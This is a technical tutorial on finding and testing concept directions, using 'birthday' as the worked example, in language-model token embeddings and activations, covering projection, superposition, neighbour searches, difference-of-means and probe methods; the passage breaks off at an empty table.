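# Finding directions in a language model's embedding space that stand for concepts such as "birthday"

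## Embedding spaces, coordinates, directions and planes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It represents each word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Many concepts, such as a sentiment, a language or a place, correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. A researcher who finds the direction for a concept can measure how strongly the concept is present in a text, or push the model's writing toward it. "Birthday" is a convenient concept to practise on because it has its own common word and many related words and phrases (cake, candles, turning forty), and anyone can inspect its vectors in several public models.

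### From " birthday" to the next word

A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts text into tokens before the model receives it, so the model's input is tokens instead of letters. Tokens are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in the older small models. *LLM Basics* warns beginners that a token usually includes the space before a word and that capital letters matter. The model therefore treats " birthday" with a space, "birthday" without one and " Birthday" as different strings. If a string has no token of its own, the tokeniser breaks it into pieces, so " Pickle" may become " P" and "ickle".

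Each token has a number that identifies one row of a large table called the embedding matrix (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). This row is the token vector. In GPT-2 small, an early public model from OpenAI, each row holds 768 numbers, and the whole table holds about 38 million. The lookup doesn't depend on context, so " birthday" gets the same 768 numbers in a sentence about a party as in one about the birthday paradox in probability.

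Context comes in through the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the model as a stack of layers around a shared channel, the residual stream. At each token position the stream starts as the token vector. Every layer then reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

new vector = old vector + attention's contribution + feed-forward contribution

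Attention brings in information from earlier positions, while the feed-forward part processes each position separately. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position for one text. Halfway through the layers, the activation at " birthday" in "Yesterday was my grandmother's birthday" can also contain information about the grandmother and yesterday.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies it by a second table, the unembedding, which has one row per token. Each token's score is the dot product of its row with the final vector, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. At the position of " birthday", the model predicts the token *after* it, perhaps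 " party" or " cake". It predicts " birthday" itself one position earlier, at the end of "Happy".

People use "embedding space" for both the table of fixed token vectors and the activations at any later layer. Both have the same number of coordinates, so code that takes a direction from one and applies it in the other will run, but the result may mean little. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a map for each layer of eight models that translates the layer's activations into a form the unembedding can read. In two models with 32 billion parameters, the unembedding ranked the model's eventual choice first about 20% of the time from the translated activations of the first layer, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. Without the translation, it recovered almost nothing until the last stretch of layers,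 which shows that the information was present early on but along other directions.

The unembedding is not simply the inverse of the embedding. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, in which each token's vector goes straight to the unembedding. At best, this model can predict the tokens that usually come next, such as "Obama" after "Barack", whereas an exact inverse would return "Barack". GPT-2 uses the same table for the embedding and the unembedding, but most newer models learn a separate table for each.

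### Measuring along a direction

A coordinate, which many writers call a dimension, is one fixed slot in the vector, such as number 374 of 768. A direction is a vector of length 1 that can combine any number of coordinates. Each coordinate therefore also defines a direction, with a 1 in its slot and 0 everywhere else. Whether that direction deserves more attention than any other depends on how the model is built.

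Two coordinates are enough to show the arithmetic. Take an invented activation (2, 1) and an invented birthday direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The projection of the activation on the direction is their dot product:

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors. The activation (2, 1) has length √5, about 2.24, and the birthday direction has length 1, so the cosine is 2.0 / 2.24 = 0.89, an angle of about 27 degrees. If the activation doubles to (4, 2), the projection doubles to 4.0 but the cosine stays at 0.89. Projection measures how much of the activation lies along the birthday direction, while cosine measures how closely the two align, regardless of the activation's size.

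The same example shows how to change an activation. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to subtract the current projection from the desired one and add that many units of the direction. (The paper first subtracts a vector that is the same for all inputs; it is zero here.) Raising birthday from 2.0 to 3.0 means adding one unit, which gives (2.6, 1.8). Ablation removes the component entirely, which gives (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). This vector has zero projection on the birthday direction but keeps the part of the original activation at right angles to it.

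Two directions that don't lie along the same line span a plane. Projecting an activation onto a plane gives two numbers, rather than the one given by projecting onto a single direction. Two numbers are enough to record an angle, which seems necessary for representing some concepts, such as the days of the week.

*LLM Basics* warns against picturing token vectors as points and asking which one is nearest, because ordinary distance is not used to calculate the scores. The scores are dot products, and the layers typically work on a normalised copy of the stream, which has lost most of the information about overall length.

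### The linear representation hypothesis

That a concept should have a direction at all is an empirical claim, known as the linear representation hypothesis. In the informal version that Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from, high-level concepts correspond to directions in some representation space. Written out, an activation *h* is a sum:

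h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *v* is a concept's direction and each α is the amount of that concept in the text. The hypothesis is only that the model records its result in this linear form. Working out that "she blew out thirty candles" concerns a birthday may still take many layers of complex, nonlinear computation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives a reason to expect the linear form: most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, and the next layer can pick out a direction with a single weighted sum.

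The idea that directions can stand for concepts is older than today's models. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took word vectors from a small recurrent language model, subtracted "man" from "king", added "woman", and got a vector very close to "queen". The example became famous with word2vec, a much faster way of making word vectors, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. That paper mentions in a parenthesis that the search for the nearest word excludes the words in the question. When Linzen (2016) allowed those words as answers in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was the starting one in 93% of cases, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" would typically give "king". For plurals, taking the nearest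 neighbour of the singular, with no vector arithmetic, was right 70% of the time. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) found that accuracy on the standard test set fell from 0.74 to 0.21 when the input words counted as possible answers. The offsets carry some information, but much of the demonstration's success came from excluding the input words. Language models' token tables show a similar partial regularity. In the exercise *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, the average difference between countries and their capitals accounted for 18.58% of the variance in held-out pairs, against 0.25% for a random vector.

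The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, that all the features a network uses are directions, and a weak form, that some are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and counts 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, up from five at the end of 2022. Circular representations of weekdays and months are evidence against the strong form. Many findings support the weak form, including directions for sentiment, latitude and longitude, and grammatical number, but it is almost impossible to refute because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues would prefer researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and test texts for each claim.

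The result can depend on how the researcher defines the concept. In a small network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes (classifiers that take a weighted sum of the coordinates) told black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. They reached 99% when the labels were changed to "my stone" and "your stone". A search for birthday could go wrong in the same way if the model represents "today is this person's birthday" and the researcher has labelled every text that mentions a birthday. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can drift from layer to layer and from language to language, so even a good direction may not work elsewhere.

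### More concepts than coordinates

A space with 768 coordinates can contain at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens surely needs to represent more concepts than that. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the model stores more concept directions than it has coordinates, with some overlap between them. The overlap can be small because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. When McCormick, in *Reading and Writing with Projections*, drew two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, their cosine was −0.017. Theory predicts about this size, typically one over the square root of the number of coordinates, which is 0.036 for 768 coordinates.

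Interference between concepts is easy to see in two dimensions, where no more than two directions can be perpendicular to each other. In this example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, stand for birthday, invoice and volcano, so any two have a cosine of −0.5. The table shows the projections for three invented activations in which each concept is either absent or present with strength 1.

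| Concepts present | Activation | Birthday | Invoice | Volcano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Birthday and invoice | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only birthday is present, the overlap does no harm as long as later steps treat negative readings as zero, which a common type of artificial neuron does. When two concepts are present, each reading is at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were. Superposition therefore works only if concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once, as is the case in most sentences.

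Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn this packing during training. They gave a network five synthetic features of unequal importance and only two coordinates. When all the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally sparse features, the best arrangement is the triangle above. Elhage and colleagues were wary of generalising these regular shapes from toy networks to real models.

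Because concept directions overlap, a text that doesn't involve birthdays will rarely have a projection of exactly zero on the birthday direction. Suppose fifty other concepts are present at strength 1, along random directions in 768 coordinates. Each typically adds or subtracts about 0.036 from the birthday projection. These contributions partly cancel, leaving noise of about √50 × 0.036, or 0.25, which would hide a faint birthday signal but not a strong one. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate overlapping directions, assume that concepts overlap in this way.

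### What "the model encodes birthday here" can mean

Saying that a direction stands for "birthday" can mean three different things. The first is that a weighted sum of the coordinates distinguishes birthday texts from others, including texts that weren't used to choose the weights. The second is that changing the embedding along that direction changes the output, so that adding the direction makes the model write about cake. The third is that the model itself uses the direction, meaning that on ordinary text its later layers depend on it and its predictions get worse without it. Lee and colleagues mainly distinguish between the formation of a representation and its use, and criticize the literature for often conflating the two.

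Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that reading and changing involve different mathematical objects. Suppose that, for the earlier activation (2, 1), the list (0.6, 0.8) serves both as the weights of a probe and as a vector to add. If we rewrite the model so that its first coordinate is twice as large, and adjust everything downstream to match, the activation becomes (4, 1). The vector to add must stretch in the same way, to (1.2, 0.8), but the probe must shrink to (0.3, 0.8) to still give 4 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The two lists were identical only because of the units in which the model happened to store its numbers. A probe that detects birthdays well may therefore be a poor vector to add for getting the model to write about them.

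It is harder to show that a model uses a direction than to show that changing the direction affects its output. A large enough push along a direction can produce activations that never occur on ordinary text, and the model may then talk about birthdays through a mechanism it does not normally use. Ablating the direction, or removing it, on ordinary text gives better evidence, but it can make a direction the model uses look unused. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* reports that a simple linear fit on the token vectors recovers the number of characters in each token very accurately. One reader then removed that direction from the embeddings of Pythia-70m, a small public model that can judge where a line of fixed width should break. Character counts should matter for that task, yet removing or adding the direction had little or no effect. A reply reported that the same kind of intervention in another model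 had a large effect on ending lines after 80 characters. Both commenters suspected that token length might be represented along more than one direction, in which case removing one of them would prove very little.

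## Looking for a concept in the fixed token vectors

The easiest place to look for a concept is the table of token vectors. A public model's table can be downloaded and searched with a few matrix multiplications, without collecting texts or running the model. The search starts from words, so it can only find what the model stores about " birthday" before it processes any context. For a concept with a common word of its own, that may be enough to find a first candidate direction.

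### Preparing the vectors

The search begins with forms of the word, such as " birthday", "birthday", " Birthday" and " birthdays", and perhaps translations such as "Geburtstag" or "cumpleaños". Only those that are single tokens have their own vector. Averaging these vectors keeps what they share and weakens their differences, such as a capital letter or a leading space.

Whether including translations in the average helps depends on the model. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (Wen-Yi and Mimno, 2023) compared the token vectors of two families of multilingual models. In mT5, a token's 50 nearest neighbours came from 7.61 writing systems on average and were frequently translations of it. In XLM-RoBERTa, a linear classifier could tell writing systems apart with 99.2% accuracy, so averaging across scripts would mix the concept with strong script information.

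If a model has separate input and output tables, a direction found in one is of little use in the other. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a version of the small model OLMo-1B with separate tables, a token's input and output vectors had an average cosine of only 0.012. Another version uses one table for both input and output. After fitting a linear map between the tables, this shared table was more similar to the separate output table (0.719) than to the separate input table (0.525). In a model with a shared table, such as GPT-2, two tokens may therefore be neighbours because the model predicts them in the same places. For example, it might predict both " birthday" and " anniversary" after "Happy".

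The next step is to subtract the average of all the token vectors. Cosine measures angles from the origin, and in some models all the token vectors lie to one side of it. For example, if the vector for " birthday" were (5, 1), the vector for " invoice" were (5, −1), and the average were (5, 0), the two tokens would look almost identical, with a cosine of 24/26, or about 0.92. Subtracting the average would turn them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

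Real tables can be nearly as lopsided. According to *Mech Interp Puzzle 1*, the average cosine between two tokens is above 0.9 in a small GPT-Neo model but closer to 0.3 in GPT-2 small. The GPT-Neo figure is high because the model's average vector is very large, and a typical token has a cosine of about 0.95 with it. *Mapping the semantic void* reports that in GPT-J, an older open model with 4,096 coordinates, the average vector lies 1.718 from the origin, while most tokens are about 2 from the origin and 1 from the average. At those distances, two unrelated tokens would have a cosine of about 0.74.

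Many newer models have much less of this problem. *LLaCO* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.016 to 0.030 for eight recent models, so subtracting the average vector changes little in those models.

### Reading the nearest neighbours

After centring the vectors, the search computes the cosine between " birthday" and every other token and sorts the results. The top results are usually disappointing because many are variants of the same word. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026), which proposes replacing the learned table with one computed from spelling, examined the nearest tokens to various words in six models. For "run", the five nearest tokens in DeepSeek-V3-Base were all "run" with different capitals, spaces or punctuation, so "running", "runner" and "ran" did not appear. In the two word families that gave the cleanest measurements, about two thirds of the top five were variants of this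 kind.

The first entries for " birthday" will therefore probably be other ways of writing "birthday". They confirm that the lookup works but add nothing about the concept. It helps to strip spaces and punctuation, ignore capitals, merge the duplicates and read the next fifty entries. Common words tend to give better lists. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) suggests that common tokens are more likely than rare ones to have neighbours of similar meaning.

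Related words may also share a direction without being close to each other. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, observes that "cat", "Cat" and "cats" cluster tightly while "cat" and "dog" are less similar, and speculates that the two animals each point partly along a common "animal" direction. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If " cake" and " candles" each have a cosine of 0.3 with a birthday direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. But the average of ten such words would have a cosine of about 0.7 with the birthday direction, because the unrelated parts partly cancel. Averaging a well-chosen set of words can therefore reveal a direction that would not show up among the neighbours of any single word.

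### Averaging the differences between pairs

The average of the vectors for birthday words also contains everything else the words have in common, such as being English nouns about parties. Subtracting the vector of a matched word from each one removes some of this, using pairs such as " birthday" and " wedding", " cake" and " bread", or " candles" and " lamps". Each difference contains something of birthday plus whatever else separates the two words, and averaging the differences keeps what they share. If the comparison words are all ordinary household objects, the result may be a direction for festivity, so some of them should come from other celebrations.

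The last step is to project every token vector onto the averaged difference, sort the tokens by the result, and read both ends of the list. Birthday words that weren't used to build the direction should appear near the top. The bottom shows what the comparison words contributed. Subtracting the embedding table's average vector from every token doesn't change the direction, because the average cancels in each pair's difference, but it does affect the ranking if the projection uses cosines.

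The best evidence for this method comes from scales with two opposite ends. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built directions for 28 scales, including kind–cruel and foolish–wise, from the token tables of Google's Gemma 3 models. For each scale they used ten pairs of antonyms:

d = (1/10) × sum over the pairs of (a − b) / ‖a − b‖

Here *a* and *b* are the token vectors of the two antonyms, and ‖a − b‖ is the length of their difference. Dividing by this length gives every pair equal weight. Kozlowski and colleagues then used a survey in which people in the United States had rated 301 words on the same scales, with about 24 people rating each word on each scale. The cosine between a word and a scale's direction correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models gave similar but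 somewhat weaker results. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings and one of 0.3 for only 9%, so on some scales the cosine is a poor predictor of how people rate an individual word.

The 28 scales also overlapped heavily. Kozlowski and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the words' scores. Three components explained 40 to 55% of the variance, compared with about 11% if the scales were unrelated. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found three such components in human ratings: good versus bad, strong versus weak, and active versus passive. Gemma's first component matched good versus bad, its second was closer to bland versus vivid than to weak versus strong, and its third roughly matched active versus passive.

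Because of this overlap, editing a token vector has side effects. Kozlowski and colleagues moved each word's vector along one scale by 35% of its length, restored the original length, and asked the model which of two antonyms it associated with the word. In their illustration, moving "winter" towards beautiful also makes the model more likely to call it kind. Across pairs of scales, the side effect was proportional to the cosine between the two directions, reaching about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model.

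A birthday direction will probably also overlap with other scales, such as good–bad. If its cosine with good–bad is 0.3, moving one unit along it also moves 0.3 units toward good, and pleasant words with no connection to birthdays will rise in the sorted vocabulary. Comparing the new direction with a few antonym scales shows how large the overlap is. But removing the overlap doesn't always help. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied a transformation that removes correlations across the vocabulary, agreement with human ratings fell by about 20%. People think of birthdays as pleasant, so some of the overlap may be part of the concept.

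Relations between particular words are only partly regular, as with word2vec. The 18.58% of variance from *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, read as a squared cosine, implies a typical cosine of about 0.43 between the average country–capital difference and the difference for a new country. That is far above chance, but a true word2vec relation should explain close to 100% of the variance. Guha computed "king" minus "man" plus "woman" from a language model's token vectors and found "queen" among the 40 nearest tokens but not first, even after excluding every token that contained "king", "woman" or "women".

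### Separating meaning from spelling

The fixed token vectors hold a lot of information about spelling. *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings* describes 26 linear probes on GPT-J's token vectors, one for each first letter. The probe with the highest cosine similarity to a token's vector matched the token's first letter for about 98.7% of 46,893 tokens. These included the tokens used to train the probes, so the figure may overstate accuracy on new tokens. When prompted, GPT-J itself named the right first letter for 96.7% of tokens.

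In the same experiments, the researchers edited the token vectors. After they removed the component along the correct letter's direction, GPT-J still named that letter about 94.5% of the time. But when they added a different letter's direction, GPT-J named the new letter in about 94% of 300 trials, and often still gave a recognisable definition of the word. The letter directions can therefore control the answer, although GPT-J must also have other information about the first letter.

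The tokens " birthday", " birth" and " birthplace" all start with "birth", so a direction built from them may represent that spelling rather than the concept. The set should also include words such as " cake" and " candles", which are spelled differently.

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used attention heads in Llama-2-7b to separate the meaning of words from their spelling. A head is one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and some heads specialise in copying from earlier text. Concept induction heads copy a word's meaning, while token induction heads copy its exact tokens. Each head has a matrix that determines what it extracts from an activation and writes into the residual stream. They added up the matrices of the 80 strongest concept induction heads to make a "concept lens", then multiplied each word's activation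 by it. They built a token lens from the token induction heads in the same way.

Feucht and colleagues then tested analogies such as "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China", which should give "Beijing". For capitals, the nearest word was correct 47% of the time with the raw activations and 80% of the time with the concept lens, which is about as often as the model itself answered correctly after seeing five examples. The token lens raised accuracy from around 30% to around 80% on analogies that involve changes of spelling, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance".

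The test was easier than a search of the full vocabulary because only words from the same task could be answers. It was harder than the original word2vec test in one way, because the words in the question also counted as possible answers. Keeping only the 256 strongest of the lens's 4,096 directions did not reduce accuracy, which suggests that the information needed for these analogies lies in a small part of the space.

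This method requires running the model, unlike the rest of the search. Feucht and colleagues put each word after a short phrase, such as "She travelled to" for places, and took the activation at the word's last token. For "birthday", the phrase could be "We celebrated her".

### Where the search fails

Many birthday expressions have no token of their own. "Turning forty" and "birthday cake" are phrases, and the tokeniser may split even a single word such as "piñata". For phrases, it is better to let the model combine the pieces than to average their vectors. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that averaging loses the order of the pieces, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector. They took 500 words that are single tokens in five models, split each one in two ("air" and "port" for "airport"), and tried to pick out the original word's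 direction from all 500. These directions were J-lens vectors, which come from a token's effect on the model's later output instead of from the token table. Using the first piece or the average of both succeeded for between 23.4% and 66.8% of words, depending on the model. The rate rose to at least 98% when they ran the model on the two pieces in a short prompt and used the resulting activations.

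Words with two senses, such as French "anniversaire" (birthday or anniversary), cause a different problem because they have only one token vector. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) studied how older word vectors such as word2vec represent the senses of a word like "tie", which can be clothing or a drawn match. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes a model in which such a vector is roughly an average of the sense vectors, weighted by how often each sense occurs. Suppose one sense accounts for 90% of uses and the two sense vectors are equally long and at right angles. The word's vector then has a cosine of 0.99 with the common sense and 0.11 with the rare one, so the rare sense will hardly show up among the word's neighbours. A language model's later layers can still separate the senses of a word like "bank" in "river bank" and "central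 bank".

The length of a token vector often depends on how frequent the token is. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones, but this is not universal. In the output table of OLMo-1B early in training, Lopardo and colleagues found that length increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then decreased, while lengths in the separate input table had barely changed from their starting values. The cosine between two token vectors ignores their lengths, but length still affects the difference between their vectors. If a rare word's vector is twice as long as a common word's and at right angles to it, their difference has a cosine of 0.89 with the rare word and −0.45 with the common one, so it mostly represents the rare word. Scaling each token vector to length 1 before subtracting prevents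 this.

Equalising the lengths does not remove all information about frequency. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found that token counts could still be extracted after the model's normalisation step, which makes the lengths nearly equal. If the birthday words are all rarer than their comparison words, the resulting direction may partly represent rarity, so the pairs should also match in frequency. Tokens that hardly occurred in training may be especially misleading. Some of them, including GPT-J's " SolidGoldMagikarp", lie very close to the average vector. Centring leaves little of them, so their cosines with other tokens may be mostly accidental.

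Finally, a neighbour list can look meaningful by chance. Guha proposes a threshold for each model, above which a similarity is likely to be meaningful: the average cosine between tokens plus two standard deviations. Without centring, this is 0.055 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Gemma 2 9B, so a cosine of 0.2 would pass only in Llama. But the threshold is lenient for a search through a whole vocabulary. If the cosines followed a bell curve, nearly 3,000 of Llama's 128,000 tokens would pass it for a typical word. Even a random direction in 4,096 coordinates would have a cosine of about 0.07 with its nearest token, which is above Llama's threshold.

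A direction's nearest tokens can also seem to share a theme when the direction is random. By one researcher's rough estimate, a fifth of random vectors in GPT-2 large have several nearest tokens with an evident common theme. For one random vector, many of the ten nearest tokens were third-person singular verbs. A simple safeguard is to make lists of the nearest tokens for twenty random directions, mix in the birthday list with the original search words removed, and ask someone who doesn't know the concept which lists have a theme. If the estimate is right, about four of the random lists would seem to have one.

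## Computing a direction from texts with and without the concept

The token table has the same vector for " birthday" in every sentence, and no vector for "she turned forty on Sunday". To find a direction that covers both, a researcher collects texts that involve birthdays and similar texts that don't, runs the model on all of them, records the activations, and computes a direction that separates the two groups. The computation takes seconds, so most of the work is choosing the texts, which is also where researchers make most of their mistakes.

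Computing directions by running the model on prompts seems to work better than taking differences between token vectors. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods for 15 common nouns. It added each direction to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while the model completed sentences, and had another model score from 0 to 2 how clearly the completion shifted toward the intended word. On sentences that already suggested the word, the prompt-based directions averaged 1.28 and the token-table directions 0.43. The comparison somewhat favoured the prompts, because Wang and colleagues chose the layer and strength to suit the prompt-based directions and then applied the token-table directions at the same layer, eleven layers away from the table.

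### Which birthday, and compared with what

"Birthday" could mean the word, the celebration or a person's date of birth, and each needs different texts.

*AutoLexSteer* has a good design to follow for the word. Wang and colleagues asked the model, in short prompts, to guess a word from clues. To separate "bank" from "treasury", they put "money" and "finance" in both prompts, then added "teller" and "account" to one and "bonds" and "reserve" to the other. The shared clues keep the prompts close in meaning, so the difference between the activations should mostly reflect what distinguishes the two words. For "birthday" and "anniversary", both prompts could contain "card" and "yearly", with "candles" and "age" added for "birthday" and "couple" and "marriage" for "anniversary". Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words, and kept only about 130 after removing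 pairs whose lists gave away the answer, differed in length by more than two tokens, or failed other checks.

For the celebration, the texts should be scenes and stories, preferably including some that never use the word "birthday". A date of birth is a number, so there are no "with" and "without" groups to compare. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) therefore used a form of regression. The researchers collected people whose birth years the model could state, recorded an activation for each person, and looked for the few directions along which the activations varied most closely with the stated year. In Llama-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 coordinates, a small number of directions predicted the model's answers. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) fitted the same kind of regression to birth years in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. These directions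 represent the year of birth. The day and month repeat every year, so a single direction may not be able to represent them.

The comparison texts matter as much as the birthday texts, because the direction contains whatever differs between the two groups. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a very broad comparison. The method takes the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracts the average activation for 100 unrelated nouns in the same prompt. This needs only one prompt per concept, but the result for "birthday" would contain everything that distinguishes birthdays from ordinary nouns, such as being an event and being pleasant.

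Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for emotions in *From Stories to Features*. A direction for calm, computed against the average of many mostly negative emotions, largely represents good versus bad feeling. They therefore define every direction by a pair, such as calm and anxious, and treat the same concept paired with a different opposite as a different direction. A birthday has no opposite, so the researcher has to compare it with related concepts, as with the word pairs from the token table. If the comparison texts are about weddings, the direction should still represent age, candles and the one person at the centre of the party, but little of the festivity.

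The table gives some careless designs for a birthday direction, with a repair for each.

| Birthday texts | Comparison texts | What the direction may represent instead | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday parties | Office meetings | Parties | Compare with weddings, farewells and ordinary parties |
| "Happy birthday!" messages | News reports | Greetings | Compare with "Happy anniversary!" and "Congratulations!" |
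| Any text with the word "birthday" | Any text without it | The word itself | Include birthday scenes that never use the word |
| Prompts that the model answers "yes, a birthday" | Prompts that it answers "no" | The answer "yes" | Reverse the question for half the texts |

How much of the unwanted concept ends up in the direction depends on how unevenly it is spread between the two groups. Suppose that 95% of the birthday texts are greetings, compared with 5% of the others, and that the two concepts simply add in the activations. The difference between the groups' averages is then:

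birthday + (0.95 − 0.05) × greeting = birthday + 0.9 × greeting

Suppose the birthday texts also contain greetings that the other texts lack, so that the computed direction is the sum of a birthday vector and a greeting vector. If these vectors are at right angles and the greeting vector is twice as long, the sum has a cosine of 0.89 with the greeting vector and only 0.45 with the birthday vector. A researcher might then label the direction "birthday" even though it mostly represents greetings.

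The last row of the table is based on *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), which examined directions computed from a model's successes and failures at judging whether one sentence contradicts another. When the sentences did contradict each other, nearly all the successes were answers of "contradiction" and nearly all the failures were answers of "entailment". Comparing successes with failures was therefore almost the same as comparing the two answers, and the direction mainly captured a preference for one answer.

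A direction computed from a narrow set of texts can point the wrong way for other texts. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied how Llama-2-13B represents true and false statements. Statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated into true and false along one direction, and statements of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along nearly the opposite one. A truth direction computed from the first kind would therefore classify true statements of the second kind as false. In the larger Llama-2-70B, both kinds separated along a common direction.

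### Layers and token positions

A text of 200 tokens in a model with 32 layers gives 6,400 activations, and the researcher has to decide which to keep. The position of the word " birthday" is often a poor choice, because the activation there also holds a lot of information about the word itself. Marks and Tegmark had this problem when they recorded activations at the last word of each statement. The activations sometimes differed mainly by word, so statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false. They recorded at the full stop instead, after finding that swapping activations there changed whether the model classified the statement as true or false.

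Scherbakov and colleagues measured how strongly a concept's direction reflects the current word and the preceding words at different layers of Qwen3-8B, using 3.3 million tokens of generated stories. They scored each word by how typical it was of stories with or without the concept, and correlated the scores with the activations' projections on the direction. The correlation for the current word fell from 0.36 near the first layer to 0.075 at the output. The correlation for the preceding words levelled off around layer 12 and was 0.44 at layer 22 of 36. From layer 7 onward, the signal was clearest at punctuation marks, followed by function words such as "the" and then content words. A birthday direction from an early layer may therefore mostly respond to words like "candles", while one from the middle layers is more likely to respond to what the passage has been about.

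Middle layers are a sensible default. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used a layer about 44% of the way through each of three models, where detection was within 0.004 AUROC of the best layer they tried. They recorded the embedding only at the last token of each text. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged over all tokens after the first 50, which suits a story in which the concept comes and goes. For a one-sentence birthday text, the final full stop is the simplest choice. The same rule has to apply to texts with and without the concept, or the direction will also reflect the difference in token position.

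### Difference of means and linear probes

The simplest formula subtracts one average from the other:

d = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation on the birthday texts and μ₀ is the average on the comparison texts. Dividing *d* by its length gives the direction. This method requires no training or tuning. If each birthday text has a matched partner, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same *d*.

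A linear probe starts from the classification instead. The usual kind, logistic regression, estimates the probability that activation *h* comes from a birthday text as:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The direction is *w* divided by its length. When there are more coordinates than texts, many sets of weights can classify the training texts perfectly, so researchers add a penalty on large weights. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) rescales every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, then trains with a penalty of strength 10. The resulting weights apply to the rescaled activations, and dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation converts them for use on raw activations.

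The two methods differ because the difference of means ignores how the activations vary *within* each group. The probe takes this variation into account, and for bell-shaped groups with the same spread its direction has a simple formula, which statisticians call the Fisher discriminant:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹d

The matrix Σ is the within-group covariance. It measures how much each coordinate varies among texts in the same group and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together.

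An invented example with two coordinates shows the effect. Birthday texts are higher than the others by 1 on the first coordinate and by 0.5 on the second, so d = (1, 0.5). Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1, and they have a correlation of 0.8 because both rise when a text is cheerful. Then:

Σ⁻¹d = (1 / 0.36) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5, 0.5 − 0.8 × 1) = (1.67, −0.83)

This is proportional to (2, −1), which has a cosine of only 0.60 with the difference of means. The second coordinate gets a negative weight even though birthday texts score higher on it. It serves as a measure of cheerfulness, so subtracting it from the first coordinate removes most of the variation unrelated to birthdays.

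| Direction | Cosine with the difference of means | Gap between the group averages | Standard deviation within a group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
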